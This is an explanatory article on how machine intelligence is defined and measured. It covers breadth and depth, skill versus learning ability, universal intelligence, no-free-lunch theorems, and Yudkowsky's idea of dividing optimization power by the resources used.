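# Narrow and General, Weak and Powerful Intelligence: Efficiency as a Measure of Machine Intelligence

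## What narrow, general, weak and powerful mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a computer program. People often describe these machines as narrow or general, depending on how many kinds of task they handle, and as weak or powerful, depending on how much they achieve. Some researchers think that a system's efficiency, meaning how much it achieves for the resources it uses, comes closest to what "intelligence" ought to mean.

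### Basic terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as winning a game, translating a paragraph or booking a flight. A *domain* is a group of tasks that share a subject and a set of rules, as chess problems and chess games do. There is no official list of domains, so people can disagree about how many a system covers. A *resource* is anything a system uses to do a task, such as energy, computation, time, money, data or actions.

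Engineers wrote many early AI programs by hand, rule by rule. Developers build most current systems by *training* them. They run the system on a very large number of examples, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. A *language model* is a system trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models that have been trained further to follow instructions.

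A *benchmark* is a standard test made up of inputs for which the testers already know the right output, and a rule for scoring the system's outputs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because every team takes the same test and can rerun it cheaply. Researchers usually judge language models on many benchmarks. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the usual ones include GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

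### Breadth and depth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) laid the two questions out as a grid in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They wanted to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) more precisely, since it is a loose term for a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The columns show breadth, which they call generality, and the rows show depth, which they call performance. They measure performance against adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a machine's English writing only with the writing of people who are literate and fluent in English.

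| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

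A general system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may exceed its level on some of them. The last column is three years old, so it shows how the grid works but is a poor guide to where today's models stand. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) makes the same distinction by requiring both the "versatility" and the "proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Breadth comes in degrees, so two columns are rather few, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes an alternative scheme with five grades of breadth.

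Four cases show how far the two questions come apart.

Bees and beavers are narrow but not weak at what they do. Bees build hives well, and beavers build dams that can turn a stream into a pond, but neither animal builds what the other does.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a standard example of a narrow machine. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. According to IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, it was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament controls. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it had neither the data nor the design to succeed in any domain other than chess. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign of narrowness is that if the context or the job changes a little, people typically have to reprogram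 or reconfigure the system before it works as well again.

A person can look at the hive and the dam, learn to build either, and then try a dam with a honeycomb core. But most people play chess badly. A person is general without being especially powerful in any one domain picked at random. Some researchers reject even the word "general" for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that people are good only at the tasks that matter to their existence, and that they think themselves general because they can't see their own blind spots. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody can sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their head. This is a fair objection to calling people general in an absolute sense. It is a much weaker objection to calling them more general than a beaver or Deep Blue, since a person can still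 learn a far wider range of tasks than either.

A current language model is the hardest of the four to place. It can draft a contract, explain a proof and write software, so it is much broader than Deep Blue. Chilson and Schwitzgebel judge such models more general than the standard narrow systems but arguably still considerably narrower than people, with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few adults would show. They add that this judgment depends on how one divides up domains and tasks. It also depends on the date, because models improve quickly and a weakness documented a year ago may be gone. A model's depth varies from task to task, so no single level describes it.

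Breadth alone does not make a system more powerful. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post in an online forum, gives a toy example in which a mind has three abilities and its power is their product. Suppose that equal effort would build a mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10, one with 20, 20 and 5, or one with 100, 5 and 5. The products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful. The numbers are invented, and other numbers would favor the all-rounder. The result depends on how much effort each extra point of ability takes, which is an engineering question that can't be settled by calling a system narrow or general.

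### Power and efficiency

Writers call a system "powerful" whether it achieves a lot by using a lot of resources or by using a little very well. It is clearer to use two words. *Power* is how much a system achieves in total, regardless of the resources it uses. *Efficiency* is how much it achieves, or learns, for a stated amount of a stated resource.

The Kasparov matches show the difference between power and efficiency. Deep Blue won by brute force in 1997, when it examined 200 million chess positions per second, according to IBM. Kasparov had beaten an older version a year earlier. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article from the computer magazine *BYTE*, puts that version's speed at 100 million moves per second and its advantage over Kasparov at 33 million to 1, which implies that he looked at about three moves per second. Kasparov and the machine were close enough in power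 at chess to trade matches, but his results per position examined were tens of millions of times better in both. The ratio would be different for other resources, such as money or years of preparation, and can't be worked out from the chess result, so a claim that a system is "efficient" is incomplete unless it names the resource.

Large gaps of this kind also exist between machines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys attempts at ARC-AGI, a family of benchmarks made of abstract puzzles, and finds systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs by more than a factor of a thousand. An efficient system can also be weak. A honeybee runs on tiny amounts of sugar, but it produces only a hive and some honey.

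Intelligence is often defined as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains or environments, but this definition does not separate efficiency from power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a conversation in which someone responded to this definition by asking whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Heads of state achieve a great deal, but they do it with a treasury, an army and a civil service. *Disentangling competence and intelligence* gives the reverse example of an agent that loses its legs and so achieves fewer goals in many environments, though its mind is the same as before.

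Dividing by resources handles the president fairly well. The treasury and the army count as resources he used, so the result reflects how well he used them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a definition along these lines. The missing legs are harder to handle, because a body isn't used up the way money is, and someone has to decide whether to count it as a resource at all.

### Skill and the ability to learn

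*Skill* is performance on a given task at a given time. A system can be highly skilled and still be unable to learn anything new. Chollet traces the two ideas to the early decades of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI by skill, as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A later paraphrase of his colleague John McCarthy describes AI as making machines do tasks they have never seen and were not prepared for. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through something new.

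In people, skill at a particular task usually comes with general ability, and Chollet uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability to learn, which could have served for many other skills. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come from its programmers. Chollet sees this difference as the source of an old complaint that critics stop calling an achievement intelligent as soon as a machine manages it. In his view, the complaint confuses the researchers' intelligence with the program they made.

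Chollet argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough *priors*, which are whatever it brings to a task before encountering it, or enough *experience*, the information it receives while learning. A high score reached this way is little evidence of how the system would cope with something unfamiliar, so he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

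Morris and colleagues still want to judge AGI by skill, meaning what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. But they count the ability to learn new skills among the things a general system must be able to do, so their definition partly overlaps with those based on skill acquisition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares the two kinds of definition and finds that one based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet it, while one based on skill acquisition may be so restrictive that its benchmark only measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

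The better measure depends on what the system is for. Chollet grants that skill is the right measure when the only goal is to handle the task as specified. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays, for example, has little reason to care whether the software could learn chess. How a system learns matters a great deal, however, to a forecaster who wants to know what it will do with tasks nobody has thought of yet.

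### Searle's weak and strong AI

The philosopher John Searle used "weak" and "strong" for a separate question, whether a machine has a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a very useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching symbols to symbols, and he passes out answers that a native speaker could have written, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot be enough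 for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. A system could beat every human at every task and Searle would still deny that its program gave it a mind. A program that understood even one sentence would vindicate strong AI, however poorly it performed. Morris and colleagues leave the question aside because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. Confusingly, many people now use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI and "strong AI" to mean AGI. When "weak" is used as the opposite of "powerful", a weak system is one that achieves little.

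### The choices a measurement makes

Quantifying these qualities requires several decisions, and there is no standard for making them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" because there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one figure, and no fixed budget of resources. The decisions come in roughly this order.

1. Which tasks to set. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend tasks that vary in format and difficulty and that testers keep private, because a system that has already met the answers in training may be repeating them.
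2. How to score the result. A score can be a share of correct answers, a number of wins or a rank among people, and someone must decide how to combine scores from different tasks. One system can also give very different results when it repeats the same task. Its score depends partly on its *harness* too, the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can use during a test. Burnell and colleagues liken this to giving a person a calculator.
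3. Which resource to count, if any. A test of skill alone can skip this step, while a claim about efficiency cannot.
4. Which humans to compare with, and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the skill in question. A model that writes passable legal briefs would look impressive beside the wider public and ordinary beside lawyers.
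5. What to conclude. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into any one result. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that such scores may go with in people, and one absurd mistake doesn't show that it lacks them.

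## Deciding how general a system is

Whether one system counts as more general than another depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each one gets. Changing the tasks or the weights can reverse the ranking of the same two systems.

### A worked example

A hypothetical test has five tasks: chess, translation, arithmetic, drawing and route planning. System A scores 100 on chess and 0 on everything else. System B scores 60 on all five. To get one number for each system, the tester gives every task a weight, so that the weights total 100%, then multiplies each score by its task's weight and adds the results.

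| Weights | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each task | 20 | 60 |
| 70% on chess, 7.5% on each other task | 70 | 60 |

B's result is 60 whatever the weights, because all its scores are the same. A's result rises with the weight on chess and passes B's once chess has more than 60% of the total weight.

An equally weighted average depends on how the tester divided up the tasks, so equal weights aren't neutral. Suppose the tester replaces the chess task with seven smaller ones (openings, endgames, speed chess and so on) and A scores 100 on each. A now has a perfect score on seven of the eleven tasks and an equally weighted average of about 64, so it beats B.

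The rule for combining scores matters too. If the tester multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, a single zero makes the result zero, so A gets 0 and B still gets 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider formulas of this kind, in which serious incompetence at an important task drags down the total. They argue that any such formula would still be arbitrary, because if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, someone can always propose another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

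Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A system that scored 70 on all five tasks would beat B under any weighting. A and B can't be ranked this way, since each beats the other on at least one task, but a tester can report the weights at which their ranking flips.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by hand. They started from the definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and took "wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate. Their formula is a weighted sum like the one in the example, with infinitely many tasks:

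Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, meaning a set of rules that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and it earns a dollar for each correct guess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so an endless coin game would have to shrink its payouts over time.
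- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A long random string has high complexity, because no short program prints it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 10 more bits counts for 1,024 times less.
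- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

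Deep Blue gets a very low score under this formula. Chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, chooses the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. They are less sure about people, who might not score that high compared with some learning algorithms because much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

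The formula does not account for resources. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of prepared answers, so in the terms used here they measure power rather than efficiency.

Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no procedure can work out K for every environment. A tester could search for the shortest program that gives the right description by running programs in order of length, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow. The tester can therefore find a short description without being able to prove that there isn't a shorter one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means a calculation can keep approaching the answer but never finishes.

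An approximate test is still possible. Legg and Hutter suggest testing the agent in randomly generated environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test, made up of sequence puzzles, uses a measure of this kind. It gives "a, d, g, j" (next letter: m) a complexity of 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter: g) a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter describe people's results on the C-Test as intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that test-takers only predict letters and never have to act on an environment and deal with the consequences.

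### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the program. If the language had a built-in command for chess, a very short program could describe the game. Chess would then have a large weight, and Deep Blue would move up the ranking.

Any of these machines can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. But the weights depend on K exponentially, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter accept that a new reference machine can change which agent scores higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple.

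Hutter later helped show how large the effect can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. The paper constructs an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that opens with AIXI's move, and the maximum reward forever to any agent that opens with a different one. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different opening move scores at least 0.999. Every other environment still has some weight, so the new measure is as valid under the definition as the old one.

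They also proved that for any behavior a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts that behavior's score as close to the maximum as one likes.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference machines unnatural. Their proofs do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether Deep Blue counts as more general than a person. But ruling out unnatural machines requires a definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter found none that worked. One researcher had tried to average over all machines, based on how easily they can imitate each other, but that average does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

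### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics argue that no system could be general in any strong sense. They cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, about how well learning methods do on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a hidden rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of three pictures, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees that the first two pictures are "yes" and has to predict the third. Two of the eight rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the third picture. If all eight rules are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whatever method it uses.

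The same reasoning applies to cross-validation, a common method that scientists trust for choosing between learning programs. A researcher hides part of the data, trains each program on the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares a scientist who does this with one who uses another rule. The theorems give no reason, before looking at the world, to prefer the first scientist's conclusions. Preferring cross-validation amounts to assuming that some kinds of problem are more likely than others.

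So the theorems rule out a method that is best when every possible problem counts equally, but they allow methods that do better on the problems that actually come up. Legg and Hutter reply to the objection this way, since their formula gives simple environments more weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) adds that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. The designers of such an algorithm can justify it by showing that it does as well as possible given those hypotheses, without claiming that it suits every problem.

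*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses the theorems to argue that an AI able to do anything computable is infeasible. It also argues, more simply, that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Both arguments work against a system that is supposed to do everything equally well, but they are much weaker against one that handles most of the tasks people do, because those tasks overlap. Someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again to study law. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, though it can also hurt when they compete.

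### Two practical schemes

Researchers who want a usable test generally start from human abilities. The *Levels of AGI* grid described earlier sets a threshold on most cognitive tasks, and the chatbots of 2023 reached only its first general level, "Emerging". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the next level, "Competent", matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

A threshold on "most tasks" avoids averaging, but the result still depends on how the tester counts tasks. Suppose the threshold in the worked example is 60. A passes one task out of five, and B passes all five. If the tester splits chess into five tasks, A passes five out of nine, which is most of them.

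*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its task list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which grew out of decades of research on human test results. The theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general ability at the top and more specialized abilities below. Hendrycks and colleagues built a set of tests from it and found that AI systems had what they called a "jagged" profile. The systems did well on tasks that draw on a lot of knowledge but very badly at some basic abilities, especially storing new long-term memories.

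A profile like this is more useful than a single grade because it shows which ability is missing. An average can hide that a system with wide knowledge can't remember what someone told it last week. The profile covers systems from 2025, so it doesn't show where the models of 2026 stand.

Using human abilities as the list also has a problem that Legg and Hutter raised in 2007 about giving human intelligence tests to machines. Such tests rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't a collection of special-purpose tricks for answering common test questions. This is a safe assumption about people, but programmers can build a machine that is one. Legg and Hutter cite a program that got a respectable IQ score, and they argue that a machine of this kind could be next to useless outside the test. A broad set of tests makes such a machine harder to build but doesn't remove the problem, since developers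 can also train a system on many kinds of test at once.

Different schemes can also lead to different answers about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks this claim against six approaches to defining AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the approach looks at | Is the claim correct? |
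|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position in a classification of capabilities | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is not a useful yes-or-no category | No answer |

A single author chose and judged the definitions, so another reader might fill in some rows differently. But the rows would probably still conflict, because the approaches measure different things.

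### Whether people are specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that people are specialists, and its main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Programmers can now fairly easily write software that plays far better than he does. The paper concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

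Carlsen's weakness against software is an example about depth. It shows that people have limited power at chess, but a system can be mediocre at a very large number of tasks and still be broad. The paper's answer is that adapting to a task should mean reaching a high level at it. How general people are then depends on where that level is set. They can learn an enormous variety of tasks if good human performance is enough, but they fail at chess and arithmetic if only the best machine performance counts.

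Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to the paper, they hold that the human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people never have enough of these. With finite memory and a finite life, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

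Both sides have a point, but neither standard separates people from other systems very well. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer can run any program, so only the ability to *learn* the program could set people apart. And if all computable problems count equally, every finite system covers almost none of them, and a person looks no more general than Deep Blue. A useful standard falls between these extremes and compares systems on a list of tasks that somebody has reason to care about.

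The paper's own proposal also needs such a list. The paper argues that the field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. It proposes judging such AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's idea of measuring learning. But counting only important tasks gives some tasks a large weight and others none, and a shipping company would list different tasks than a hospital would.

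### Whether abilities fall on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to ranking minds from less to more intelligent. They call this ranking the linear model and point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on it. A chart of intelligence rising exponentially needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

They distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that people are used to, from *strange intelligence*, which combines abilities far above the human level with errors that few people would make. They expect AI to be strange. They think general intelligence varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions, and that any way of weighing these against each other is arbitrary. For example, recognizing a cup on a cluttered table and solving a word puzzle both take sophisticated processing, but they see no obvious reason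 to treat the two as amounts of the same thing.

The best evidence on the other side is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this correlation in a single number called *g*. If AI abilities were correlated in the same way, the choice of weights would matter less, because most choices would give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that we can't assume a correlation found in one species also holds for machines. Researchers can test whether it holds for AI, and the answer could differ between generations of models.

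Once somebody has chosen a list of tasks, testers can avoid weights by making only the comparisons that hold on every task, as with the system that scored 70 throughout. This fails for the full range of environments in Legg and Hutter's theory. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent there does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents behave differently, each does better than the other in some environment. Ranking them therefore requires weights, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view.

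An arbitrary scale can still be useful if people use it consistently. A consumer price index is partly arbitrary, because statisticians have to decide how much bread counts relative to rent. By tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, they can still learn something about inflation, even though another basket would give a different figure. A fixed set of AI tests can show progress in the same limited way, but it can't show that a system has surpassed people in intelligence as such.

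### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They compared several language models' scores on ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark, with the models' rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that scored higher on the puzzles were not reliably the ones people preferred. Puzzle scores were also a poor predictor of performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text.

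They define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from a distribution that gives each task a probability. This is the weighted average from the worked example, with probabilities as the weights. One advantage is that the definition doesn't assume a hidden quantity called intelligence explains the scores. But it doesn't settle which tasks to include, and their example shows why this matters. One engineer designs a robot for handball, badminton and polo, and another designs a robot for handball and badminton only. Only the first robot succeeds at polo, because its designer included polo in the list of tasks.

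Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can mislead, because two models can have the same average even when one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. They therefore plot each model's success against task difficulty and measure how widely its successes are spread along the difficulty scale. A small spread is supposed to mean that the model handles easy tasks reliably and that its success then falls consistently as difficulty rises. They define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by this spread.

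That formula makes sense only for comparing models with about the same power, because it can rate a more capable model as less general. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 2, the second model's spread is about 2.8 times as large. It therefore counts as much less general, although it can do everything the first one can.

Some researchers would object that intelligence is real and explains why a capable person or model does well at many tasks. Dhar and colleagues reply that the tasks may simply make overlapping demands, in which case the overlap explains the performance without any extra quantity. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is only to know how a model performs on a known range of tasks. It is less helpful for predicting what a model will do with a task outside that range, because the prediction has to rest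 on something that carries over to the new task.

They also show mathematically that testing a model on more tasks gives a more reliable estimate of its average performance. Asking more questions about the same few tasks doesn't have the same effect, because part of the error comes from which tasks the tester happened to draw. But the estimate applies only to the distribution the tasks came from. A test with a hundred kinds of chess problem would measure a system's chess ability very precisely, but not its generality.

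## Dividing what a system achieves by what it spends

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures what an agent achieves but not the resources it uses. In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested dividing achievement by the resources used. He measured achievement by what he called *optimization power*, which has some problems that carry over into the ratio.

### Optimization power

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the idea that a capable agent steers the world toward outcomes it prefers. An observer who knows those preferences can work out what fraction of the possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved.

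1. List the possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, including that one.
3. Divide this count by the total number of outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, which gives a number of bits.

Optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

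Suppose a courier wants the shortest of 1,024 routes. If she finds it, only one route in 1,024 is at least as good as her choice, so she scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. The second-shortest route would score 9 bits, the 512th-shortest would score 1 bit, and the longest would score none. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

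The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let separate achievements add up. If the courier makes two unrelated choices and gets the best of 1,024 options each time, she has found the best of 1,048,576 combinations, and the 10 bits for each choice add up to 20.

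Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the definition as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

### What the number of bits depends on

The courier's routes are easy to count, but many outcomes vary continuously. For these, the observer has to choose a *measure*, a rule for how much each region of outcomes counts. Suppose a dart lands 1 cm from the center of a board with a radius of 32 cm. If equal ranges of distance from the center count equally, 1/32 of the outcomes are at least as good, and the throw is worth 5 bits. If equal areas count equally, the inner circle is 1/1,024 of the board, and the throw is worth 10 bits. A perfect hit is worth infinitely many bits either way. *Draft introduction to optimization* accepts a similar result for numbers between 0 and 1, on the grounds that landing exactly on the best one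 would be infinitely surprising.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) weights outcomes by a default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of two bits means that a result this good had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway. A reader objected that finding the right default is most of the problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, so it should score more bits there. But to set the default probabilities, the observer must already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show.

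The number of bits also depends on whose preferences rank the outcomes. If the courier is paid by the mile and wants the longest route, taking the shortest earns her zero bits. The same reader was reluctant to attribute great optimization power to a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home all day, although that person gets the outcome they rank highest.

Often the observer has to guess the preferences, and a careless guess can make any event look like an achievement. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. An observer who guesses that some mind wanted exactly that sequence has to credit it with achieving 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore allows an observer to assume a goal only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens. Naming one particular sequence of 30 flips as the goal takes about as many bits as listing the flips, so it doesn't shorten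 the description. A commenter pointed out that an unlikely result can also be evidence against a mind. If every optimizer that could have been at work would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

A rare result isn't always much better than a common one. In a discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter imagines a problem where solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. A system needs only one bit of optimisation to reach that half, and another 100 bits could add no more than 0.01. Defenders of the measure reply that the gain is small because the problem itself leaves little room for improvement.

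*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that counts how much better one outcome is than another, but doesn't find one that works. It uses utilities, which are numbers for the strength of a preference. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, describes the same preferences and shouldn't change the score. The post tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome, which solves this problem. But then anyone can push the score toward zero by adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one with no chance of happening.

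Rare results can also be easy to reach. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), compared two programs that each output 10 million binary digits. The first has to make all the digits the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code are enough. The second has to produce a pleasant song as an audio file, which is much harder but scores fewer bits because far more outputs qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once, and that it would be harder than the second for someone testing outputs blindly. He thinks people judge how impressive a solution is by a more complicated standard, which includes the work of finding the program. This answer is consistent, but it means that a large number of bits can't by itself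 show that a system is clever. Dividing by resources makes the problem worse, because the first program also uses almost no computation.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky said that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in a single arbitrary domain. His full definition was that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes narrow systems such as Deep Blue. "Efficient" refers to a division:

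Intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Yudkowsky had two main arguments for dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses. One came from a conversation with a senior AI researcher who wanted to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, its processing speed and the amount of information coming in from its sensors. Yudkowsky thought the measure should divide by these resources instead of counting them in the system's favor. If two systems do the same task equally well and one needs twice the memory, he would call that one less intelligent. He compared the mistake to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when a good programmer solves the problem in fewer.

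The other argument was that if intelligence were only the ability to achieve a lot in many domains, evolution would count as highly intelligent. Natural selection has worked across a huge range of domains, and it produced the bee, the beaver and the human brain. But it can only test a design in living organisms, and most variations fail. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. The student can reason about whole classes of designs at once without building each one.

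Yudkowsky estimates that evolution has taken 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments, and he expects that human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would produce something overwhelmingly better than biology. Nobody can run that comparison, but it is hard to doubt that the engineers would do better.

One objection is that evolution must be efficient because it built efficient thinkers. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses a designer with its product, since Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play chess as well as it did. Another objection is that evolution isn't just blind trial and error, because it has produced better ways of searching, such as sexual reproduction and mutation rates that change under stress. These make evolution less wasteful than simple mutation and selection, though it still took billions of years to produce efficient thinkers.

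How efficient evolution looks depends on which resource we measure. Evolution requires no spending on salaries or computers, so it would look extremely efficient if we measured money.

### Later versions of the ratio

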